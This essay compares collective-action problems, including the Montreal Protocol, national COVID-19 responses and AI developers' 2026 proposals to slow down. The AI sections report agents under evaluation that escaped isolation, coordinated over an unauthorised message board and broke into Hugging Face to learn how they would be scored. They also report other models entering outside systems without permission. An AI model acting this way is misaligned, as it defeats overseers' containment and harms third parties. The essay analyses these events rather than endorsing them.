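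Enforcement depends on whether members of an agreement can withhold something that outsiders need. Under the Montreal Protocol, this was trade in CFCs. Advanced chips could serve the same purpose, as some proposals for AI treaties assume, but only if the countries that control the supply agree with each other and outsiders can't make their own chips before the threat works. A country that expects AI to bring military dominance may also accept a greater loss of trade than any country would have accepted to keep using CFCs.

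Breaches of an AI agreement would also be harder to detect than breaches of the Montreal Protocol, because a secret training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere to measure. In 2018, scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. Even with air samples, members of the Protocol are still trying to explain why the air contains more of one greenhouse gas, HFC-23, than countries' reports imply, and at their November 2026 meeting they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. An AI agreement would have to rely on inspecting data centres, tracking chips and protecting insiders who report a breach.

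## Comparison across countries: COVID-19 as a test

In the first months of 2020, almost every government had to deal with the same new virus. This makes COVID-19 a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare how different groups respond to the same problem. The pandemic is a selected case, because outbreaks that governments contain early never become famous. But comparing countries within it avoids this selection problem, since the records cover both those that did well and those that did badly.

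### One virus, very different death tolls

Reported COVID-19 deaths are a poor basis for comparing countries, because many countries tested few people or recorded causes of death unreliably. Researchers prefer excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal times. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts the worldwide total for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, 2.74 times the number of reported COVID-19 deaths. About 70% of the excess deaths occurred in 2021.

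Over the two years, deaths were 97% higher than expected in Peru, 51% higher in Ecuador and 49% higher in Bolivia. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had very few excess deaths, although Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world and the virus mostly killed old people. Nearby countries also differed. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) reports that Bulgaria, Namibia and Bolivia each lost more than 4 people per 1,000, while Turkey, Angola and Colombia each lost no more than 2.

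Smaller gaps between countries tell us much less. Only 100 countries had monthly national death records, including just 6 of 47 in Africa, so the rest had to be estimated with models. Estimates can be wrong even where records are good. Msemburi and colleagues first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany and 11,300 for Sweden, then changed how they predicted the normal number of deaths and got 122,000 and 13,400. Germany's estimate fell from about 2.3 to 1.5 excess deaths per 1,000 people, while Sweden's rose from 1.1 to 1.3, which reduced a large gap to one within the margin of error. They warn against ranking countries on such figures and treating the result as a verdict on governments.

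Death tolls also don't measure what countries gave up to keep them low. Australia closed its borders and for a long time stopped most of its citizens from leaving. Supporters point out that most of the country lived almost normally for nearly two years. Critics think the lost freedom, schooling and income outweighed the lives saved. People who agree on the numbers can therefore disagree about whether Australia's response was adequate. Peru's results are harder to defend on either count. Peru imposed one of the strictest early lockdowns in Latin America, and its economy shrank by about 11% in 2020.

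### Why the preparedness rankings misled

In October 2019, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second, while New Zealand was 35th. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published attempts to check these scores found that they did not match how countries fared in the pandemic. One of these, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a weak link between higher scores and more reported deaths per million by July 2020.

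Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries are better at counting their dead. According to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with about 3% more reported deaths 300 days after a country's first case. After correction for missing data and age, it was associated with about 10% fewer deaths. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

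Age matters because countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, adjusted for this by calculating how many people would have died in each country at American death rates for each age group, then dividing the country's actual excess deaths by that number. Suppose the virus killed 1% of Americans over 65 and 0.05% of the rest. An old country with 2 million people over 65 and 8 million younger ones would expect 24,000 deaths. A young country with 0.4 million and 9.6 million would expect 8,800. If each had 12,000 excess deaths, their overall death rates would be the same, but the old country would have a ratio of 0.5 and the young one 1.36.

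This adjustment reversed the result for 183 countries. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found another reversal in Europe simply by using later data. In the table, a negative correlation means countries with higher scores had fewer deaths.

| Countries | Measure of deaths | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Major EU countries and Britain | Reported, early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
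| Major EU countries and Britain | Reported, by July 2021 | −0.55 |
| 183 countries | Excess, not adjusted for age | 0.11 |
| 183 countries | Excess, adjusted for age | −0.39 |

The evidence only partly rehabilitates the index. Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths estimated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, the link disappeared. They argue that those estimates rely more on reported deaths. But the institute fills gaps in the records partly by using other characteristics of a country, so its model could have produced some of the link. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

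*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers only 59 countries with complete monthly data, which reduces the problem of missing records. Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone, although splitting a small sample makes any link harder to detect. The index seems mainly to separate rich, well-governed countries from the rest.

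In Ledesma's data, too, the best predictor was the part of the index that covers a country's general condition, including its government's effectiveness. The United States came 30th out of 57 rich countries on this part and 41st on age-adjusted deaths. Ledesma and colleagues blame conflicting state policies, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages from officials. The United States had excellent laboratories and plans, but the overall score could not predict how well its government would use them.

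### What trust may explain

Bollyky and colleagues compared COVID-19 infections and deaths across 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as income, altitude and the seasons. No preparedness index was meaningfully linked to infection rates or to the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted the government more, and especially where they trusted each other more. If trust was the cause, bringing every country up to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13%.

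This fits the models in which people make a sacrifice only if they expect others to do the same. But trusting countries also tend to be more equal and less corrupt, either of which may be what helped. Some of the surveys also date from 2020 and 2021, when people may have trusted their government because it had handled the virus well. The study gives a reason to think that a government's plans matter less than whether people will follow them, but it doesn't show how a government could raise trust in time for an emergency.

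### American testing

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first case on 20 January 2020. By mid-March, South Korea had tested about 290,000 people and the United States about 60,000. The United States was at the top of the preparedness ranking, but relative to population it had done about one-thirtieth as much testing as South Korea.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing a test in mid-January and sent it to laboratories in early February, but many of them could not get it to work. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), a report by the health department's Office of Inspector General, attributes the failure to weak internal controls. BuzzFeed News, using internal documents, described a small and overburdened laboratory that Congress, CDC leaders and several administrations had neglected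 for decades. This neglect is unsurprising if voters do not reward preparedness, as Healy and Malhotra found.

A faulty kit would have mattered less if other laboratories had been using their own tests. In normal times, hospital and university laboratories could use their own tests without asking the FDA. Once the government declared an emergency, they needed the FDA's authorisation, so a rule meant to speed up new products slowed these laboratories down. The FDA also misjudged how well the CDC's test would work, according to *FDA's authorization process hindered COVID-19 tests in 2020* (Becker's Hospital Review). It waited until the end of February to let laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their applications.

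FDA officials could expect blame for authorising a bad test, but hardly any for infections that nobody detected. Companies had little reason to rush either, since the outbreak might have faded before they sold anything, as SARS, a related disease, did in 2003. Yudkowsky's theory would predict these incentives. But the FDA then made the opposite mistake. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) covers January to May 2020, when 237 developers applied for authorisation, many with poor tests. MedTech Dive quotes its finding that the agency put availability first, and that poorly performing tests reached the market as a result. By then the shortage was a national scandal, and officials faced more blame for delay than for error.

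South Korea had different incentives because it had already failed once, in 2015, when an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there. The government then changed the law so that it could approve tests quickly in an emergency. Its officials met test makers on 27 January 2020 and approved the first test eight days later. The United States could therefore have avoided its failure with institutions that another democracy already had, although South Korea built them only after the MERS outbreak.

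### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give some people the vaccine and others a placebo, then wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people, and it took from late July to mid-November 2020 for 170 of them to fall ill. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the virus, so they need far fewer people and much less time. The bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials in March 2020, and tens of thousands of people offered to take part.

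No country used a challenge trial to test the first vaccines. Britain ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial in March 2021, three months after it started vaccinating the public, and used it to study how infection develops. The researchers exposed 36 healthy young adults to the virus, and none became seriously ill.

For a volunteer in their mid-twenties, the risk of dying from an infection was roughly 1 in 10,000, so a trial that infected 200 such people would have had about a 2% chance of causing a death. By the end of 2020, more than 10,000 people were dying of COVID-19 every day. But Yudkowsky's theory again predicts caution, because a university or ethics committee that approved the trial would have had to answer for a dead volunteer, but nobody had to answer for people who died while researchers in an ordinary trial waited for participants to catch the virus.

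However, sceptics had better reasons than fear of blame. In early 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for a volunteer who became very ill, and nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. Results from healthy young people might not have applied to older people. Regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people, and researchers needed months to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find the right dose. An earlier result would have saved lives only if factories could also have delivered doses earlier.

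These trials might have saved a few weeks or no time at all, so they are a weaker example of inadequacy than the testing failure. The stronger criticism is that governments could have started preparing for them in March 2020 for very little money and decided later whether to go ahead.

### Vaccines in less than eleven months

Governments and companies did far better at developing vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and on 2 December Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Researchers had a head start from years of work on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the genetic material in two of the first vaccines.

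Government money removed another cause of delay. A company normally builds up production only after a vaccine is shown to work, because otherwise it may be left with a useless factory. Suppose the factory costs $300 million, the vaccine has a 30% chance of working, and building early would bring in $500 million of extra profit if it does. The expected extra profit is 0.3 × $500 million = $150 million, which is less than the factory costs, so the company waits. If having the doses six months sooner is worth $20 billion to the public, building early is worth $6 billion on average. A government can make building early profitable for the company by promising to buy the first doses at a price that raises the extra profit to $1.2 billion. The expected extra profit is then $360 million, so the company builds at once, and the government owes nothing if the vaccine fails.

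The American government made such a promise to Pfizer in July 2020, when it agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised them. It also paid other companies directly to develop vaccines and to start production before their trials had ended. Its commitments totalled more than $10 billion. The country had failed to supply enough tests in February, but by the summer it had changed the payoffs for a whole industry, which suggests that its institutions were capable of acting well.

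Researchers disagree about how many lives the vaccines saved. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated only about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. Watson and colleagues simulated how the virus would have spread without vaccines, assuming that people and governments would have behaved much as they did. If people and governments would have been more careful without vaccines, the estimate is too high. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that infections were less deadly and that vaccines protected less well, especially against the Omicron variant.

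Even by the lower estimate, the vaccines were a success. They saved one life for every 5,400 doses, or about $105,000 per life at Pfizer's price of $19.50 a dose, not counting the cost of giving the injections. But people over 60 account for about 90% of the lives saved in this estimate, so the case for vaccinating the young was much weaker.

Rich countries bought most of the early doses for themselves. COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to cover 20% of the population in poorer countries by the end of 2021, but many fell short. Watson and colleagues estimated that reaching the target everywhere would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries than vaccines did. As the theory of collective action would predict, governments were good at buying vaccines, which mostly benefited their own citizens, and much worse at sharing them.

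### What governments changed afterwards

In May 2025, WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of negotiation, but left the hardest part for an annex. Under the annex, countries where an outbreak starts would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of this as a donation. Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex, which was still unfinished in late 2026. No country can sign the agreement until governments adopt the annex, and 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The dispute is about who should pay, as in Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition.

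The United States left WHO in January 2026 and will not be bound by the agreement. WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. But amendments to the existing International Health Regulations took effect in most countries in September 2025, creating a new level of alert for pandemics.

The essay *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, written almost six years after the pandemic began, bases much of its case on comparing the money governments promised for preparedness with what they provided.

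| Programme | Planned or pledged | Provided so far |
|---|---|---|
| HERA, the EU's health emergency authority, 2022–27 | €4.5 billion | €3.6 billion |
| US preparedness plan of 2022 | $88.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Pandemic Fund, for poorer countries | $3 billion | $3.1 billion |

These figures support the title less well than the essay suggests. The essay gives HERA's total as €3.28 billion, but its yearly amounts add up to €3.64 billion, about 81% of the plan with time still to run. The Pandemic Fund got what donors had pledged, although it says it needs another $1 billion. Only the American plan collapsed, because Congress never approved the money. As one reader objected, this is evidence that politicians did not care enough in the first place, not that they learned a lesson and then forgot it.

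The American shortfall is still hard to justify. If a comparable pandemic has a 1% chance of occurring each year and would cost the United States $5 trillion, the expected loss is $50 billion a year. A programme that reduced this by a fifth would be worth up to $10 billion a year. In August 2025, the American government instead cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind its greatest success of the pandemic.

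Funding is also only a rough measure of learning. Another reader of the essay noted that some of the most useful changes, such as removing regulatory barriers to challenge trials, would cost hardly anything. Several countries have held major inquiries, including Britain, Sweden, Norway, Australia and New Zealand. The British inquiry concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, one caused by influenza. A correct diagnosis is a form of learning, but recommendations protect nobody until a government carries them out. Scientists and manufacturers have learned to design and produce mRNA vaccines at scale. The essay accepts this, but adds that many people came away believing that vaccines don't work or that governments can't be trusted, which could make the next response harder.

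"Almost nothing" is therefore too strong. But technology has improved faster than public institutions, and some governments have since given up some of their gains.

### Would people act on a warning from AI?

Many AI optimists expect a warning shot, a smaller disaster that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to respond. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, used the pandemic to question this hope in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). A "slow takeoff" is still fast by ordinary standards. In the definition she uses, world output doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Some researchers find this scenario reassuring because people could learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem.

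Krakovna argued that governments had all three advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had experience of SARS, but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month to watch the epidemic in China, but most did not stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. In March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu, and those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. She expected the same with AI, where the danger is less tangible, but called her argument fairly speculative.

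The comparison between countries weakens Krakovna's first point. Experience did help where it was direct and painful, as in South Korea. She later noted that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, and took some hope from this. But a faster reaction was not always useful. Canada and Britain, for example, banned travel from affected countries when Omicron was already spreading at home.

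Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the two cases are alike. He expected the pandemic to have posed many new problems, whereas the basic reasons AI systems pursue the wrong goals should change little as the systems become more capable. He gave up part of this argument when others pointed out that governments had also failed at problems they already understood. His other points are stronger. Governments took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough for AI if there are years to make the main decisions, though he conceded that without an obvious crisis, nothing might force those decisions. He also argued that developers can correct faults in weak systems before they build stronger ones, whereas nobody can completely prevent new viruses from appearing. Krakovna answered that better laboratory safety and less contact with wild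 animals would at least make pandemics rarer.

Shah's last point depends on developers using the opportunity, and their response to the security incidents of 2026 is better evidence of whether they will than the pandemic is. His point about time also applies only if progress is gradual. Another critic thought COVID-19 resembled a sudden takeoff more than a slow one, because the virus went from unknown to everywhere within months. Krakovna accepted that the response in 2020 was more comparable to a response to a takeoff lasting months. For a slow takeoff, she thought the better comparison was how little governments had prepared before 2020, despite years of warnings.

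Nate Soares of MIRI was more pessimistic in 2022. He had told colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. His test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought a ban should be easy because only a few researchers want to do such work, whereas AI development has enormous commercial interests behind it. After a pandemic that had killed millions, he saw almost no progress and concluded that a warning shot from AI would not change much either. *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19* adds that pandemics are the easy case, since natural outbreaks provide repeated warnings and AI might provide only one.

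The test was less decisive than Soares thought. Nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory, so the pandemic was at most an ambiguous warning about gain-of-function research. Policy can also take longer than the year or two he allowed. In May 2025 the American government suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind while it worked on new rules. This falls far short of a worldwide ban, but it is more than his argument would lead us to expect.

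Critics also listed threats that governments had taken seriously, such as unsecured Soviet nuclear weapons, asteroids and terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Soares's defenders replied that AI is much harder than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. The terrorism example also shows that a shock can make governments do an enormous amount, but not that they chose the right things to do. Even if a warning shot from AI led to new laws within weeks, those laws might restrict the wrong thing.

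The essay *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* reviews the whole pandemic and predicts a middling response to AI. One reader asked what use a middling response would be if humanity dies in that case too. COVID-19 cannot show whether such a response to AI would be enough, because the disease was mild enough for countries with mediocre responses to survive.

Others object that the pandemic was not a failure of civilisation. Peru and New Zealand both have civilisation, so it can't explain why one did so much worse than the other. Some defenders answer that they are criticising only particular societies, such as the United States. That claim is easier to defend, but it no longer supports a prediction about how humanity as a whole will handle AI. A more hopeful reading is that ordinary governments can respond well. In early 2020, Taiwan, Vietnam, Iceland and several others acted sensibly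 without any knowledge or technology that other countries lacked. Pessimists reply that some of them had special advantages, such as experience of SARS or a border that was easy to close, and that AI would be a harder test.

This variation is reassuring only to the extent that one country's good response can protect it from other countries' mistakes. New Zealand could keep the virus out by closing its borders, but closing borders would not stop a disaster caused by a highly capable AI system built elsewhere. Suppose each government has a 70% chance of responding well, independently of the others, and all must do so. The chance of success is about 3% with ten governments and 49% with two, so it matters a great deal that the most capable systems come mainly from the United States and China. In practice, governments influence each other. Many copied their neighbours in 2020, and a convincing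 early response by either the United States or China could make the other more likely to respond well, while a reckless one could make that less likely.

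## Direct observation: AI developers who say they should slow down

AI developers are warning about a danger they are creating themselves, whereas COVID-19 tested how governments handle a danger that nobody wanted. According to the argument, the developers recognise the danger but can't hold back, because each would lose by doing so alone. In 2026 many of them said this publicly, and some proposed ways to slow down together. Their actions since then are the most direct evidence available, although they cover only about five months.

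### What the insiders admitted

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They saw a real risk that AI would soon improve too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. By September, 1,386 people had signed.

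Many of the developers who say they should slow down help decide how fast their companies move. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. If these companies fail to act, it will be despite senior leaders knowing about the warning.

But the signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, in case people needed them. Someone who thought a slowdown unnecessary could agree to that, and signing required almost no sacrifice. The signatories were also self-selected, so their number doesn't show what most employees think.

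The statement may matter more for what other insiders learn from it. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In 2017, Yudkowsky was hearing from AI researchers who were afraid to voice their worries in public. Nine years later, more than a thousand insiders did so together, which is roughly what we would expect from Kuran's model once a few prominent people have gone first.

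### The break-in at Hugging Face

Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation would be scored.

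The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, which makes it a good example of a warning shot. It was one of several such incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

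*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that said OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, insiders knew of the problem and the company still waited for a visible failure, as many governments did with pandemic preparedness before 2020. However, the industry did treat this near miss as a failure, which NASA largely did not do after the Atlantis launch.

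### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and because the agents at Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective".

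He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast depends on capability growing faster than developers can correct the behaviour, which is disputed. Amodei thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers used them well.

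He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. He left limits on speed to the second and third steps, which depend on other companies and governments. Someone caught in a race would behave this way, since admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than falling behind. The order also makes sense for anyone who means to slow down, because rivals will hold back only if they can check on each other.

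Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, responded favourably. They and Amodei run four of the companies that would have to slow down.

The political scientist Dave Karpf doubted that anyone should rely on them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he added that Amodei was evidently not worried enough to delay the sale.

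Whether a slowdown would benefit the leading company depends on its form. Suppose the leader is at 100 on some scale of capability, its rival is at 80, and both gain 20 points a year. If both agree to gain only 10 a year, the leader keeps its 20-point lead and gives up little. If they agree that nobody may pass 110 until safety research catches up, the leader reaches the limit in six months and the rival draws level a year later. Amodei wrote that developers could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage, which is true of the first kind of limit but not the second. Accepting the second kind would therefore be better evidence that a leader sincerely wants to slow down.

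### Who stood in the way

President Trump rejected the call to slow down and vowed not to "stifle" the technology. He treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. The companies could try to coordinate without him, but this is risky because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a good motive is a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had argued its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

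Amodei had warned that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. The government refused to protect the companies from antitrust claims, and plaintiffs have already sued them, alleging an illegal agreement. A company that promises to slow down could therefore lose ground to rivals that break the agreement, and could have to pay damages even if they all keep it. Competitors are generally free to lobby the government together, which may be one reason the employees' statement and Amodei's essay both appeal to it. If the plaintiffs proved that the companies had secretly agreed to slow down, that would also weaken the case that rivals can't coordinate.

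Another objection is that the leading companies want rules that will shut out smaller ones. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants to shape regulation for its own benefit. The worry is reasonable for rules about audits. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. The worry applies less to a cap on the most capable systems, because smaller companies haven't yet built systems that capable.

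China is the hardest part of the plan. Amodei wants to cooperate with it on safety while keeping export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. American officials may fear that China would use a slowdown to catch up, and Chinese officials may suspect that a slowdown combined with chip controls is meant to keep them behind. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it wouldn't commit either side to any restraint.

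### What companies and governments did next

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino, it calls for each company to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process.

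Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance its AI. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". In Basu's summary, the terms are that companies press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The companies' plans that week combined caution with expansion. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products designed to let AI work for longer and more independently. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".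 Such a warning is weak evidence of what a company believes, because investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out.

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR's team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their conclusions.

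It could, however, remove confidential information. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but readers often don't have enough information to check those conclusions.

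The access still led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Few companies invite such criticism from outsiders. Karpf objects that METR can do little more than criticize. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't.

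Amodei partly accepted this in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace the most advanced systems more generally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

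He also disputed the idea that a company always loses by moving first. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this "a cool dynamic" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but worried that candidates might praise a practice just to fit in. Mowshowitz also thought that even Anthropic's standards fell far short of what was needed, and that the company was speeding up the race to influence it. Competition for staff can probably spread practices that employees like and that cost little, but it is less likely to make a company delay a product that its customers are waiting for.

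On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British law on AI.

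Shared limits on development speed are still only proposals. OpenAI's Pachocki suggested in November that developers set them using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it limit speed? | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed by six companies | No | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | At work | No | Evaluators can publish criticism |
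| Amodei's outline of a law | Proposal | Yes | Legal penalties, if Congress includes them |
| Common limits on pretraining loss | Proposal | Yes | Other developers may stop holding back |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal for 2027 | Not in the announced outline | Undecided |

### Has anyone slowed down?

Pachocki supported his proposal by publishing the pretraining loss of OpenAI's own models. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the one that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. If p were always 50%, the loss would be about 0.69, and at 60% it would be about 0.51.

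METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss figures for 13 models, measured on the same sample from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that typically gave the right answer a probability of 50% would have given it about 51% after a year at the old rate and about 58% after a year at the new one.

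The change came in about February 2026, before the July statement, so it shows how fast OpenAI was moving when its staff asked for help in slowing down, but it is little evidence of whether development has slowed since. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so many of the models released in the autumn would have been in training before Amodei wrote his essay. OpenAI now offers GPT-6.2 and has a stronger model internally. The published data show no sign of a slowdown, but one that began in late September might not be visible yet.

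The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. Amodei's case depends partly on AI speeding up its own development. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a user of the forum LessWrong offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, much of the jump was ordinary progress arriving all at once, so the acceleration needn't continue.

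Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's series of posts begun in 2024, examines an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once, possibly because both benefited from the same advance in training at different times. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports another possible explanation from METR. Models differ in how well they use longer outputs, so a sharp improvement in pretraining may not show up as a sharp improvement in capability.

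Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the much greater capability that models can gain from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A company could therefore report a steady loss while its models became much more capable.

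Still, OpenAI made a sacrifice by publishing the figures. Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described this as responding in kind. No law required either rival to give up this secrecy, so the exchange is a small example of the conditional cooperation that a pessimist would expect to be difficult. But a company gives up much less by sharing past results than by delaying its next model.

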